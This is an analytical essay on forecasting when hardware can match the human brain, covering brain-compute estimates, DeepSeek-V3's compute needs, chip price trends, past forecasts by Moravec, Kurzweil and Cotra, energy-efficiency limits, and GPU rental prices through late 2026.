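Physics gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for every irreversible step in a computation, such as erasing a bit. Sandberg divided the brain's power by this minimum and calculated that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 such steps per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP to reproduce each step, that many FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but several experts he consulted were quite confident in this kind of reasoning.

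AI Impacts (2015) instead estimated how fast the brain moves information between its cells. If brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as existing computers, the brain's computing power is equivalent to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That assumption is bold, because engineers choose the ratio in computers to suit their own machines and programs.

After comparing the methods and consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. Because these estimates are based on the brain, they indicate how much computing would be sufficient, and a better design might need far less.

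Carlsmith warns that these probabilities are personal judgments and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers. The worm *C. elegans* shows how little is settled. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In principle, the missing knowledge could push the estimate either way, but Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger, partly because simple models of neurons have predicted the firing of real ones fairly well.

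### What a working AI model needs

Developers can also count the computing that existing AI models use, which requires no neuroscience. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the necessary figures for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model it released in December 2024. Language models read and write text in word-pieces, or tokens, each of which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word-piece, because it is divided into many small networks, called experts, and sends each word-piece through a few of them.

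All the parameters have to be in memory, because the next word-piece may need different experts. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes. Three of the top AI chips of 2025, with 270 gigabytes each, can hold them, with some room left for the users' text.

The arithmetic is modest by comparison. Each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

2 × 37 billion parameters = 74 billion FLOP per word-piece

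This leaves out the computation needed to relate each word-piece to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. At 20 word-pieces per second, faster than most people read, the model needs about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is a twentieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, as converted by Grace, and less than a six-hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate. The model's memory is about 150 times smaller than the 100 terabytes Moravec allowed.

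AI can have useful abilities with less computing power than the brain estimates call for, so designers can't wait for brain-sized hardware before expecting them. The brain estimates may still be correct, because DeepSeek-V3 writes, translates and programs but doesn't control a body, and its parameters stay fixed while it runs, whereas a brain keeps learning. A system may also need more computing power than it takes to produce text at reading speed, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Writing 10,000 word-pieces of reasoning takes 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could do that arithmetic in under a second, but a machine with 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s would need more than eight minutes.

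Training takes far more. For each word-piece in the training text, the computer runs the model and then calculates how to adjust every parameter it used. The adjustment costs about twice as much as the run, so the total is about six FLOP per parameter instead of two. DeepSeek reports training the model on 14.8 trillion word-pieces:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion word-pieces = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

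The arithmetic used to train the model would be enough for it to write 44 trillion word-pieces, which would take 70,000 years at 20 per second. A single H100, whose peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 10^15 FLOP/s, would need more than a century to train the model, even running constantly at that speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 similar chips for about two months.

Even this figure covers only the final training run. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that developers also do trial runs to choose a model's design and settings, so the total computing used in development can be much higher. Other kinds of AI models can also take far more computing to train than to run once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and needs 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, a billion times less.

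A forecast therefore needs separate targets for training and running a system, because the cost of training determines which organizations can create one and the cost of running it determines how many people can own or rent one. Both figures for DeepSeek-V3 describe a single design, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability.

### Fast hardware without the right software

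Carlsmith accepts the old objection that fast hardware is useless without the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. In machine learning, developers produce the software by training, which takes data and much more computing than running the finished system. Even a computer with 10^25 FLOP/s could not emulate a brain without a scan of one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares such a scan to knowing the weights, or parameters, of an artificial neural network.

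Grace answers that a hardware target is still informative. If the brain relies on simple methods, someone with enough computing power will soon find them, and human-level AI will arrive at about the same time as the hardware. If it relies on methods nobody has discovered, no realistic amount of hardware will make up for the lack of them. The truth is probably in between, in which case human-level AI is more likely to arrive around the time human-level hardware does than in an ordinary year. If the hardware arrives and nothing much happens, that will show that hardware wasn't the only obstacle.

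By some estimates, enough computing was already cheap when Grace wrote in 2015. She calculated that the amount Moravec thought necessary cost about $3 an hour. If he was right, and if software hardly mattered, robots should already have been replacing workers. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 would have cost about $1,000 an hour, and an emulation at the level of the metabolome $1 trillion an hour.

By late 2026 much more of that range was within reach. A single H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate in arithmetic speed, and a hundred of them reach the top of his 10^13 to 10^17 range. The Colossus 2 data center has an estimated 1.5 million H100s' worth of computing power, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at peak. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take that much, but an emulation at the level of electrophysiology would need almost seven times as much.

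Human-level hardware also needs enough memory, however. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 1,250 of them to hold the 100 terabytes that Moravec assigned to the brain. Memory accounts for most of the cost of a machine that meets both the speed and memory targets, and it has become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic.

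## Turning the trend into a date

A forecaster who knows what some amount of computing costs today, and how fast that price is falling, can work out when a buyer with a given budget will be able to afford it:

years to wait = doubling time × log2(price today ÷ target price)

The logarithm is the number of times the price has to halve. A machine that costs $8,000 today has to halve in price three times to reach $1,000. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, that takes about five years.

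### A worked example

At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 16 gives 8.75 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar on 16-bit numbers. The chips for a machine with 10^16 FLOP/s, Kurzweil's figure for the brain, therefore cost about $114,000. That price has to halve 6.8 times to reach $1,000, which takes about 12 years at 1.7 years per halving.

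The table repeats the calculation for other amounts. It also uses a doubling time of 2.5 years, Epoch AI's slower rate for 2006 to 2021.

| Speed in FLOP/s | Chip price at end of 2025 | Wait for $1,000 (doubling every 1.7 years) | Wait for $1,000 (doubling every 2.5 years) | Wait for $1 million (1.7 or 2.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $1,140 | 4 months | 6 months | none |
| 10^15 | $11,400 | 6 years | 9 years | none |
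| 10^16 | $114,000 | 12 years | 17 years | none |
| 10^18 | $11.4 million | 23 years | 34 years | 6 or 9 years |

These waits are for peak speed, but the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed in a 2020 forecast that AI training gets only about a third of it. At that rate, a buyer who wants 10^16 FLOP/s of useful work needs three times the peak speed and waits 2.7 years longer to get it for the same money. The price per FLOP/s is also an average over very large purchases. An H100 costs $26,000 and is sold only whole, so a buyer with $1,000 can't buy a twenty-sixth of one.

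The table also leaves out memory. Holding Moravec's 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s, which cost $32.5 million. If memory per dollar keeps growing by 9% a year, that price will take about 120 years to fall to $1,000. A designer could use ordinary memory chips instead and accept slower access. Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that ordinary memory had been getting ten times cheaper every 4.8 years.

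### Which input moves the date most

The date depends most on how much computing is required, because estimates of that amount differ by many factors of ten. Each factor of ten takes 3.3 halvings, or 5.6 years at the recent pace. Carlsmith's range for the signals between neurons, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spreads the date over 23 years. Sandberg and Bostrom's range from spiking neurons to the metabolome, 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, spreads it over 40 years.

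The doubling time affects the date less than the choice of performance target does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, puts 10^15 FLOP/s for $1,000 between five and eight years after the end of 2025, and 10^18 FLOP/s between 19 and 31 years after. Errors in today's price have little effect on the date. If Epoch AI's average is a third too high for buyers who need 16-bit numbers, every date moves by one year.

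The forecaster also has to choose a target price, and Moravec and Grace disagreed about what it should be. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. Grace did not understand why the price had to be so low. By her calculation, a $1,000 machine that lasts a few years and works 40 hours a week costs 16 cents an hour, and its work could earn at least several hundred times as much.

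Grace expected someone to build such a machine by the time its cost fell to $1 million, if not sooner. A computer that does the work of a person paid $50 an hour is worth about that much if it runs nonstop for three years, since about 26,000 hours at $50 each come to $1.3 million. If it ran only 40 hours a week, its work would be worth about $310,000.

Raising the target price from $1,000 to $1 million brings the date forward by ten halvings, or 17 years at the recent pace. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought chips with nearly 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. A company that wants to replace skilled workers can therefore afford enough computing power under many of the brain estimates, though a household can't. Omohundro's forecast of cheap and widespread machines depends on something like the $1,000 date, but a designer whose customers are large companies should plan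 for the $1 million date.

### How the old hardware forecasts turned out

In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. By Grace's conversion, that is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which cost about $340 at the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if each instruction counts as a full FLOP, the price was only $1,140, so his forecast of arithmetic speed was right. But his machine also needed 100 terabytes of memory, and $1,000 buys only about 3 gigabytes on an H100.

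Moravec later postponed his predicted date. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) gave the speed of a $1,600 Apple laptop as more than 500 MIPS. The updated version, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), gave about 10,000 MIPS for a $1,099 Apple laptop. A dollar bought about 29 times as much speed after roughly nine years, so the doubling time was about 1.8 years, up from one year in the 1990s. In 2008 Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years to close a ten-thousandfold gap between home computers and the brain, which gives a date between 2028 and 2038. Around 1999 he had allowed the same time for a millionfold gap.

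The earlier date proved more accurate because AI developers switched from CPUs to graphics processors. CPU performance has doubled only about every three and a half years since 2000. A home computer that improved at that pace from 2008 would have about 350,000 MIPS in 2026, and Moravec's target is nearly 300 times higher. Graphics processors made up the difference, but only for work that splits into many similar operations. Moravec had plotted general-purpose computers, which have not reached his target.

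Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, a blog post from around 2009, based its forecast on graphics processors, then the cheapest source of raw speed at about $2,500 per trillion operations per second in a complete system. The post estimated that human-level thought needs 10 to 100 trillion operations per second, and predicted that hardware for AI would cost a few hundred dollars, or a few thousand at most, by 2020. By the end of 2025, chips with those speeds cost $114 and $1,140 respectively. If the price fell steadily in between, 10 trillion operations per second cost about $700 in 2020, within the predicted range.

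Kurzweil's hardware forecast was much too early. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, his figure for the brain, around 2023. At the end of 2025, the chips for that cost $114,000. Even counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, the price was nearly 30 times what he forecast. Most of the error comes from the safety margin in his figure for the brain. Chips that matched his lowest estimate, 10^14, cost $1,140. He also predicted, in a passage that the Foresight Institute post quotes, that an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029. At the recent pace, $1,000 will not buy 1,000 times his figure for the brain until the 2050s.

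Sandberg and Bostrom gave separate formulas for ordinary computers and supercomputers, where an MFLOP/s is a million FLOP/s:

ordinary computers: MFLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (year − 2007) ÷ 5.6)

supercomputers: MFLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008) ÷ 3.7)

For the end of 2025, the formulas predict 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per dollar for ordinary computers and 7.5 × 10^11 for supercomputers. The average AI chip purchase provided 8.75 × 10^10, which is 39 times the forecast for ordinary computers and about a ninth of the forecast for supercomputers. The comparison favors today's chips, because Sandberg and Bostrom used results from Linpack, a test that runs on 64-bit numbers.

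Their table dates a $1 million machine that can emulate spiking neurons at 10^18 FLOP/s to 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers and to 2019 on the trend for supercomputers. The 2019 date seems to be a mistake, because their supercomputer formula gives 2026 for $1 million. It gives 2019 for $100 million, the price of the supercomputer they used to calibrate it. That date was about right for $100 million. On Epoch AI's figures, chips with 10^18 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers cost roughly $400 million in 2016 and $29 million in early 2023.

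Grace assumed that the price of computing would fall tenfold every four years. In 2015 she put the cost of running 10^18 FLOP/s at about $100,000 an hour and calculated that a machine of that speed would compete with a $100-an-hour worker in 2027. Emulations at the two finer levels would reach the same hourly cost in 2043 and 2055. With chips bought at the end of 2025 and used constantly for three years, 10^18 FLOP/s costs about $435 an hour, excluding electricity. If prices keep falling at the recent pace, that will drop to $100 in 2029.

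Renting costs far more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated) listed rates from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for an H100 in October 2026. A thousand H100s, enough for 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, would cost between $1,490 and $6,980 an hour.

| Forecast | Target | Date forecast | Date from AI chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS for $1,000 | 2020s | 2023–2026 |
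| Moravec, 2008 | the same speed in a home computer | 2028–2038 | 2023–2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 per second for $1,000 | about 2023 | about 2037 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | about 2032 |
| Grace, 2015 | 10^18 FLOP/s for $100 an hour | 2027 | about 2029 |

### Hardware dates and AI dates

Moravec and Kurzweil also predicted when machines would do particular tasks, and those predictions should be scored separately. In 2008 Moravec expected that by 2010 person-sized robots with lizard-like minds would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. He thought they would need 10,000 to 20,000 MIPS, and home computers already had 10,000. The robots did not arrive on time, so something other than processing speed must have held them back. In 2023 the forecasters Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote that robots still could not do basic tasks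 after decades of effort.

Language models came earlier than Moravec's scale would suggest. He expected robots with five million MIPS to have minds like a monkey's, and only those with 100 million MIPS to abstract and generalize. To generate text at reading speed, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or roughly three million MIPS by Grace's conversion, yet it can translate text and write programs.

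Moravec proposed a test of his assumption that ability follows computing power. If the assumption is wrong, he wrote, people will find skills that robots can't learn even with enough power to match a whole brain. Housework may be one of these skills, although a robot with the required speed would still lack the memory he thought it needed.

His date for a robot with human intellectual abilities was 2040, and Kurzweil's date for most of the software was 2029. Both dates are still in the future. If Kurzweil's software arrives on time, it will come about eight years before the $1,000 machine he expected to run it on. Unless it needs less computing than he thought, only people who can spend more than $1,000 will be able to use it at first.

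### A sceptical forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) expected hardware to remain far too expensive for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They set that cost at $25 an hour.

They started from an H100 that does 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each dollar per hour. They estimated that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's central estimate, because they think each neuron does much more computing than that estimate implies. Running a system with that much computing power would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour in 2023.

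Nvidia improved price-performance 2.1-fold in the roughly three years between the A100 and the H100, or about 27% a year. Fifteen years at that rate gives a 38-fold gain, and the paper leaves the remaining five years before 2043 for manufacturing the chips. It gives 10 to 100 times as the likely range, but even a 100-fold gain would fall well short of the 10,000- to 100,000-fold gain required by its brain estimate.

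An AI might also need much less computing than a brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the possible requirements into ten steps, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and gave each a probability of 10%. At 10^16, a tenfold improvement in hardware brings the cost well below $25 an hour, and they thought that much improvement 98% likely. At 10^17, it takes about a hundredfold improvement (48% likely), at 10^18 a thousandfold (8%) and at 10^19 ten-thousandfold (2%):

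10% × (98% + 48% + 8% + 2%) = 15.6%

They rounded this to 16% and multiplied it by nine other probabilities, which cover algorithms, training, robots, chip production, regulation, war and other possible obstacles. The result was 0.4%. If cheap computing were certain, the same multiplication would give 2.5%, so most of their doubt comes from the other nine probabilities. They also concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always produce a low number.

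Purchase prices have since improved faster than they expected. A hundredfold gain in 15 years requires improvement of 36% a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2023 to 2025. The central estimate of 49% a year, based on only three years of data, would produce a gain of about 400-fold in the same time.

Rental prices support Allyn-Feuer and Sanders better. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rate for the newest chips of $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and $5.45 in November 2026. At the later rate, Nvidia's B300 would give about 4.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each dollar per hour, almost exactly the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from for 2023. That figure was optimistic, since the lowest H100 rate they could find was $4.76 an hour. Measured from that rate, a renter's dollar buys about twice as much computing power as in 2023, a gain of only 22% a year. The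 H100 has not become cheaper to buy either. IntuitionLabs gives a reported price of $31,000 for a new one in August 2026, and Epoch AI uses $30,000 for 2023. Part of the reason is a shortage, which SemiAnalysis described in *The Great GPU Shortage* in early 2026.

Their distribution for the amount of computing is harder to defend than their hardware trend. Its lowest step covers amounts up to 10^16 FLOP/s and has only a tenth of the probability. DeepSeek-V3 already does some valuable work, though far from all, with less than a thousandth of that computing power.

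### Adding spending and algorithms

A budget of $1,000 or $1 million suits the question of who can run an AI system. A company that trains one can spend billions, and it can spend more every year. Cotra's 2020 model, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes, estimates when someone will be able to afford to train an AI that transforms the economy. It multiplies three quantities:

effective computing = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the final training run × gain from better algorithms

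Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. She described one way to get much of this gain, a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chip designs suited to AI a factor of 6, and lower prices a factor of 8, as chipmakers sold the same designs for longer and in larger numbers.

The most expensive training run in a published paper at the time had cost about $1 million. She assumed that spending would rise from there to as much as 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.

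She estimated the amount of computing required by averaging several figures from biology, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible. The largest, about 10^45 FLOP, counts the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. Her model gave a date in the 2050s.

The three quantities multiply, so the date comes much sooner than it would with hardware progress alone. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that training a human-level system would take at least 10^30, ten million times as much. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and nothing else changes, closing that gap takes 58 years.

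*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of the model, compares its predicted growth rates with actual growth. Cotra expected effective computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same gap would close in under 13 years. A 2025 assessment by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, which would close the gap in seven years.

Cotra was nearly right about spending and hardware prices. Her main error was underestimating progress in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize a task that no system has yet performed. Astral Codex Ten explains that algorithms have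 improved faster on hard tasks at the frontier of AI than on an easy task like matching the 2012 model.

This one error can move the date by more than a decade. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model that also allowed for AI speeding up its own development, with a median date of 2043. When Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's, the date became 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized Cotra's model for using single values where it should have used ranges. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

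Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace. Cotra's limit is 1% of American GDP, or about $200 billion in 2020, which a company starting at $1 million would reach after doubling its budget almost 18 times. After that, effective computing would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and algorithms improved, which is about 1.7-fold a year on Cotra's assumptions. It would grow about 4.5-fold a year if computing per dollar rose 49% annually and algorithmic efficiency rose 200%. That rate assumes researchers can keep finding improvements that quickly without ever-larger budgets.

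## What could stop the fall, and why prices rose in 2026

The dates in the previous section hold only if the price of computing keeps falling. The price could stop falling if chips no longer improve, or if demand exceeds supply and sellers charge more for chips that cost no more to make. In 2026 demand exceeded supply, and renting an H100 for an hour cost more in November than in January, even though Nvidia had launched the chip four years earlier and had since released much better ones.

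### Why voltage stopped falling

The energy needed to charge a wire on a chip grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy. Chips ran at 5 volts in the early 1990s and now run at about 0.7 volts, which cuts the energy for a given wire about 50-fold. Most of that drop came before Dennard scaling ended around 2004, because that scaling depended on lowering the voltage.

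Leakage ended this. A transistor is a switch that never turns off completely. At room temperature, the voltage at its gate, the terminal that controls it, must drop by at least 0.06 volts to cut the current tenfold. Narrowing the gap between the on and off voltages by 0.12 volts can therefore make a switched-off transistor leak a hundred times as much. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite figures that put leakage at 0.01% of the power used for switching in chips with one-micrometer features, and at about 10% in chips with 0.1-micrometer features. In the early 2000s, the industry's forecasters expected leakage to become the largest use of power by the end of the decade.

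That forecast was wrong. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around a thin raised strip of silicon and controls the current much better. One study that Ho and colleagues cite found that by 2014 leakage used less than 2% of a processor's energy. But the voltage has hardly fallen since. A 2022 industry roadmap projects that it will reach 0.6 volts, which would save only about a quarter of the energy on each wire.

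### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues estimated the best energy efficiency that the present kind of chip can ever reach. They added up the energy that transistors and wires use in one operation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They based the transistor estimate on Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, multiplied by 10 to 100 because a transistor has to hold its state reliably. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. Control circuits and other overhead could raise that to 3,000. They assumed one wire per switch, between 12.5 and 190 nanometers long. With the middle value of every range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation.

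Over the full ranges, the central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the energy, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 2.9 × 10^14. An H100 does 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

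Ho and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of graphics processors doubles about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would use up the 207-fold improvement around 2044. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that efficiency rose 55% a year for Nvidia's fastest datacenter chips. At that rate, chips would use up the improvement around 2035.

The table shows how the limit applies to a machine that matches the brain, at the paper's electricity price of ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

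| Speed in FLOP/s | Estimate it comes from | Power with H100s | Power at the limit | Electricity per hour at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central estimate | 700 watts | 3.4 watts | 0.03 cents |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 7 kilowatts | 34 watts | 0.3 cents |
| 10^18 | emulation of spiking neurons | 700 kilowatts | 3.4 kilowatts | 34 cents |
| 10^22 | emulation of electrophysiology | 7 gigawatts | 34 megawatts | $3,400 |

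At the limit, a machine performing Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second would need little more power than the brain's 20 watts. Cheap human-level hardware is therefore physically possible, unless matching the brain takes a simulation as detailed as the one in the last row. That simulation would use too much power to be cheap to run, however far chip prices fell.

The calculation covers only short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, and fetching data from memory takes far more energy. Each bit fetched from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much as the 0.15 picojoules that one operation on it takes today. When the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier serves one person, the machine reads all 140 gigabytes of parameters for every word. Each word takes about 5.6 joules,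 nearly all of it to move data. The electricity for a million words would still cost only 16 cents.

Other kinds of hardware could get past the limit. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible circuits, which would recover most of the energy that present chips turn into heat, and chips that compute inside the memory. Both would require makers to redesign their chips completely.

### Earlier predictions of the end

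In the 1990s Moravec answered concerns about such limits by saying that people had predicted the end of the trend before, and that engineers had overcome the obstacle each time. The FinFET supports his argument, because it removed a problem that the industry had expected to get worse.

Other obstacles have not changed. The capacitance of a centimeter of wire on a chip has been about 2 picofarads since at least 2007, and the 2022 roadmap projects no improvement through 2037. It also projects that the spacing between neighboring gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by then. If transistors shrink as much in the other direction, a chip of the same size will hold 1.6 times as many. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would give about 180 times as many over the same 15 years. Ho and colleagues consider the roadmap pessimistic, because much smaller transistors seem physically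 possible.

AI chips have nevertheless kept improving, by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 according to Epoch AI. Little of this came from smaller transistors. Nvidia built its Blackwell chips with nearly the same manufacturing process as the H100, but joined two large processors in one package and added circuits for shorter numbers. So, as Moravec would have expected, the trend he cared about has continued even though transistors are shrinking more slowly. But some of the methods engineers used to continue it, such as shorter numbers, can't be used for long.

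The rising cost of chip plants, which is also commonly predicted to end the fall, adds little to the price of an AI chip. A plant for the most advanced chips cost one or two billion dollars in the 1990s and costs tens of billions now. If a plant costs $20 billion and processes 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) every month for five years, its cost comes to about $11,000 per wafer. A 30-centimeter wafer has room for at most 86 chips of the H100's size. If 50 of them work, the plant adds about $220 to the cost of each. A plant that cost twice as much would add another $220 to a product that sells for $26,000 or more.

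The same holds for the B200, since the processor is such a small part of its production cost. Expensive plants do more harm by limiting supply. Only a few companies can afford them, and a new plant takes years to build, so supply can't quickly catch up when demand jumps.

### How rents can rise while chips get cheaper to make

A company that already owns a chip gains by renting it out at any price above its running cost, and a customer gains by renting it at any price below what the work is worth. The rent falls towards the running cost when chips stand idle and owners compete for customers, and rises towards the value of the work when every chip is busy and customers compete for chips. The cost of making chips affects the rent only later, by changing how many new chips companies buy.

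Electricity is a small part of the running cost. A 700-watt chip such as the H100 uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours per hour, which costs 5.6 cents at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. That is less than 2% of an hourly rent of $2.95. If the price of electricity doubled and the owner passed on the full increase, the rent would rise by about six cents.

The chip accounts for more of the rent. A $30,000 chip costs 68 cents an hour if it is used constantly for five years. The rest of the rent has to cover the server, the network, the building, staff, interest and the hours when nobody rents the chip. What remains is profit, so rents can fall if owners have to compete.

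Electricity would make up a larger share of the cost of computing if chips became much cheaper. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of power for an H100 costs about $3,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip cost a tenth as much, its owner would pay as much for power as for the chip.

The value of the work done with AI sets the upper limit on what companies will pay to rent chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, claims that AI tools can return five to ten times what they cost, based partly on its own use of them. A company that spends $1,000 on the tools and gains $5,000 would still have reason to use them if higher rents doubled their price. SemiAnalysis also helps AI companies find chips to rent and sells data about that market.

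### Rents from 2023 to November 2026

The H100 became cheaper to rent over its first few years, as most people expected of an aging chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of one-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. By October 2025 the range was $1.45 to $1.95, with a midpoint of $1.70. People in the market expected prices to drop further as Blackwell chips arrived, because those chips do the same work for much less money.

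Instead, the midpoint rose to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of almost 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to AI programs that write software, to image and video generators, and to "agents", systems that carry out many steps on their own and use far more computing than producing a single answer requires. By March, new customers could hardly find an H100 or a B200 to rent for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the same rate their customers had agreed to two or three years earlier. Some customers divided up their clusters (groups of connected chips) and sublet the parts.

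Rents kept rising through the summer. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites data from Silicon Data, a price-tracking firm, showing that the H100's rent rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Rents for newer chips rose more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Those figures come from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and the price tracker Ornn. Asianet Newsable also reported that Nebius raised its rates on 1 October, from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300.

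Some prices fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays The Information's findings, one executive had seen multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips drop by 30% to 40% within weeks. The head of another company, Featherless AI, had agreed on Blackwell contracts of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average. According to Ornn, the hourly rate for a B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

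EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the H100's price instead rose 2.1% in the week to 28 November, to $2.95. Over the same week, the H200 rose 14.7% to $6.88 and the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85. EconoTimes does not name the index behind these prices, so they are weaker evidence than Ornn's, but they suggest that the decline was uneven.

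| Date | Kind of price | H100, dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | one-year contracts, middle half | 2.70–3.40 |
| October 2025 | one-year contracts, midpoint | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | one-year contracts, midpoint | 2.35 |
| 16 October 2026 | completed rentals | 2.74 |
| 28 November 2026 | implied rental price | 2.95 |

The rows use different kinds of prices, so small differences between them mean little. Still, renting an H100 in late 2026 cost about as much as renting one on a one-year contract had in early 2023.

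### Why advertised and actual prices differ

The October figure in the table comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In the same week, the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, 29% higher than the transaction rate. Nebius was asking $4.50.

Most of the difference comes from how companies rent chips. According to SemiAnalysis, they do most of the business through contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. These customers often pay about a quarter in advance. Advertised rates usually apply to chips that a customer can rent by the hour and give back at any time. The provider keeps that rate the same for months and changes it only when too many or too few of its chips are in use. The advertised rate therefore tends to lag behind contract prices, and nobody can rent a chip at that rate while the chips are sold out.

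The reported price also depends on the method of averaging. Suppose a provider rents out 1,000 chips on contract at $2.50 and 50 by the hour at its advertised rate of $3.50. A survey of advertised rates would record $3.50, but the average across all the rented chips is $2.55. The $2.74 index gives more weight to larger rentals, while the $3.53 figure is a median of listings, regardless of how many chips customers rented at each price.

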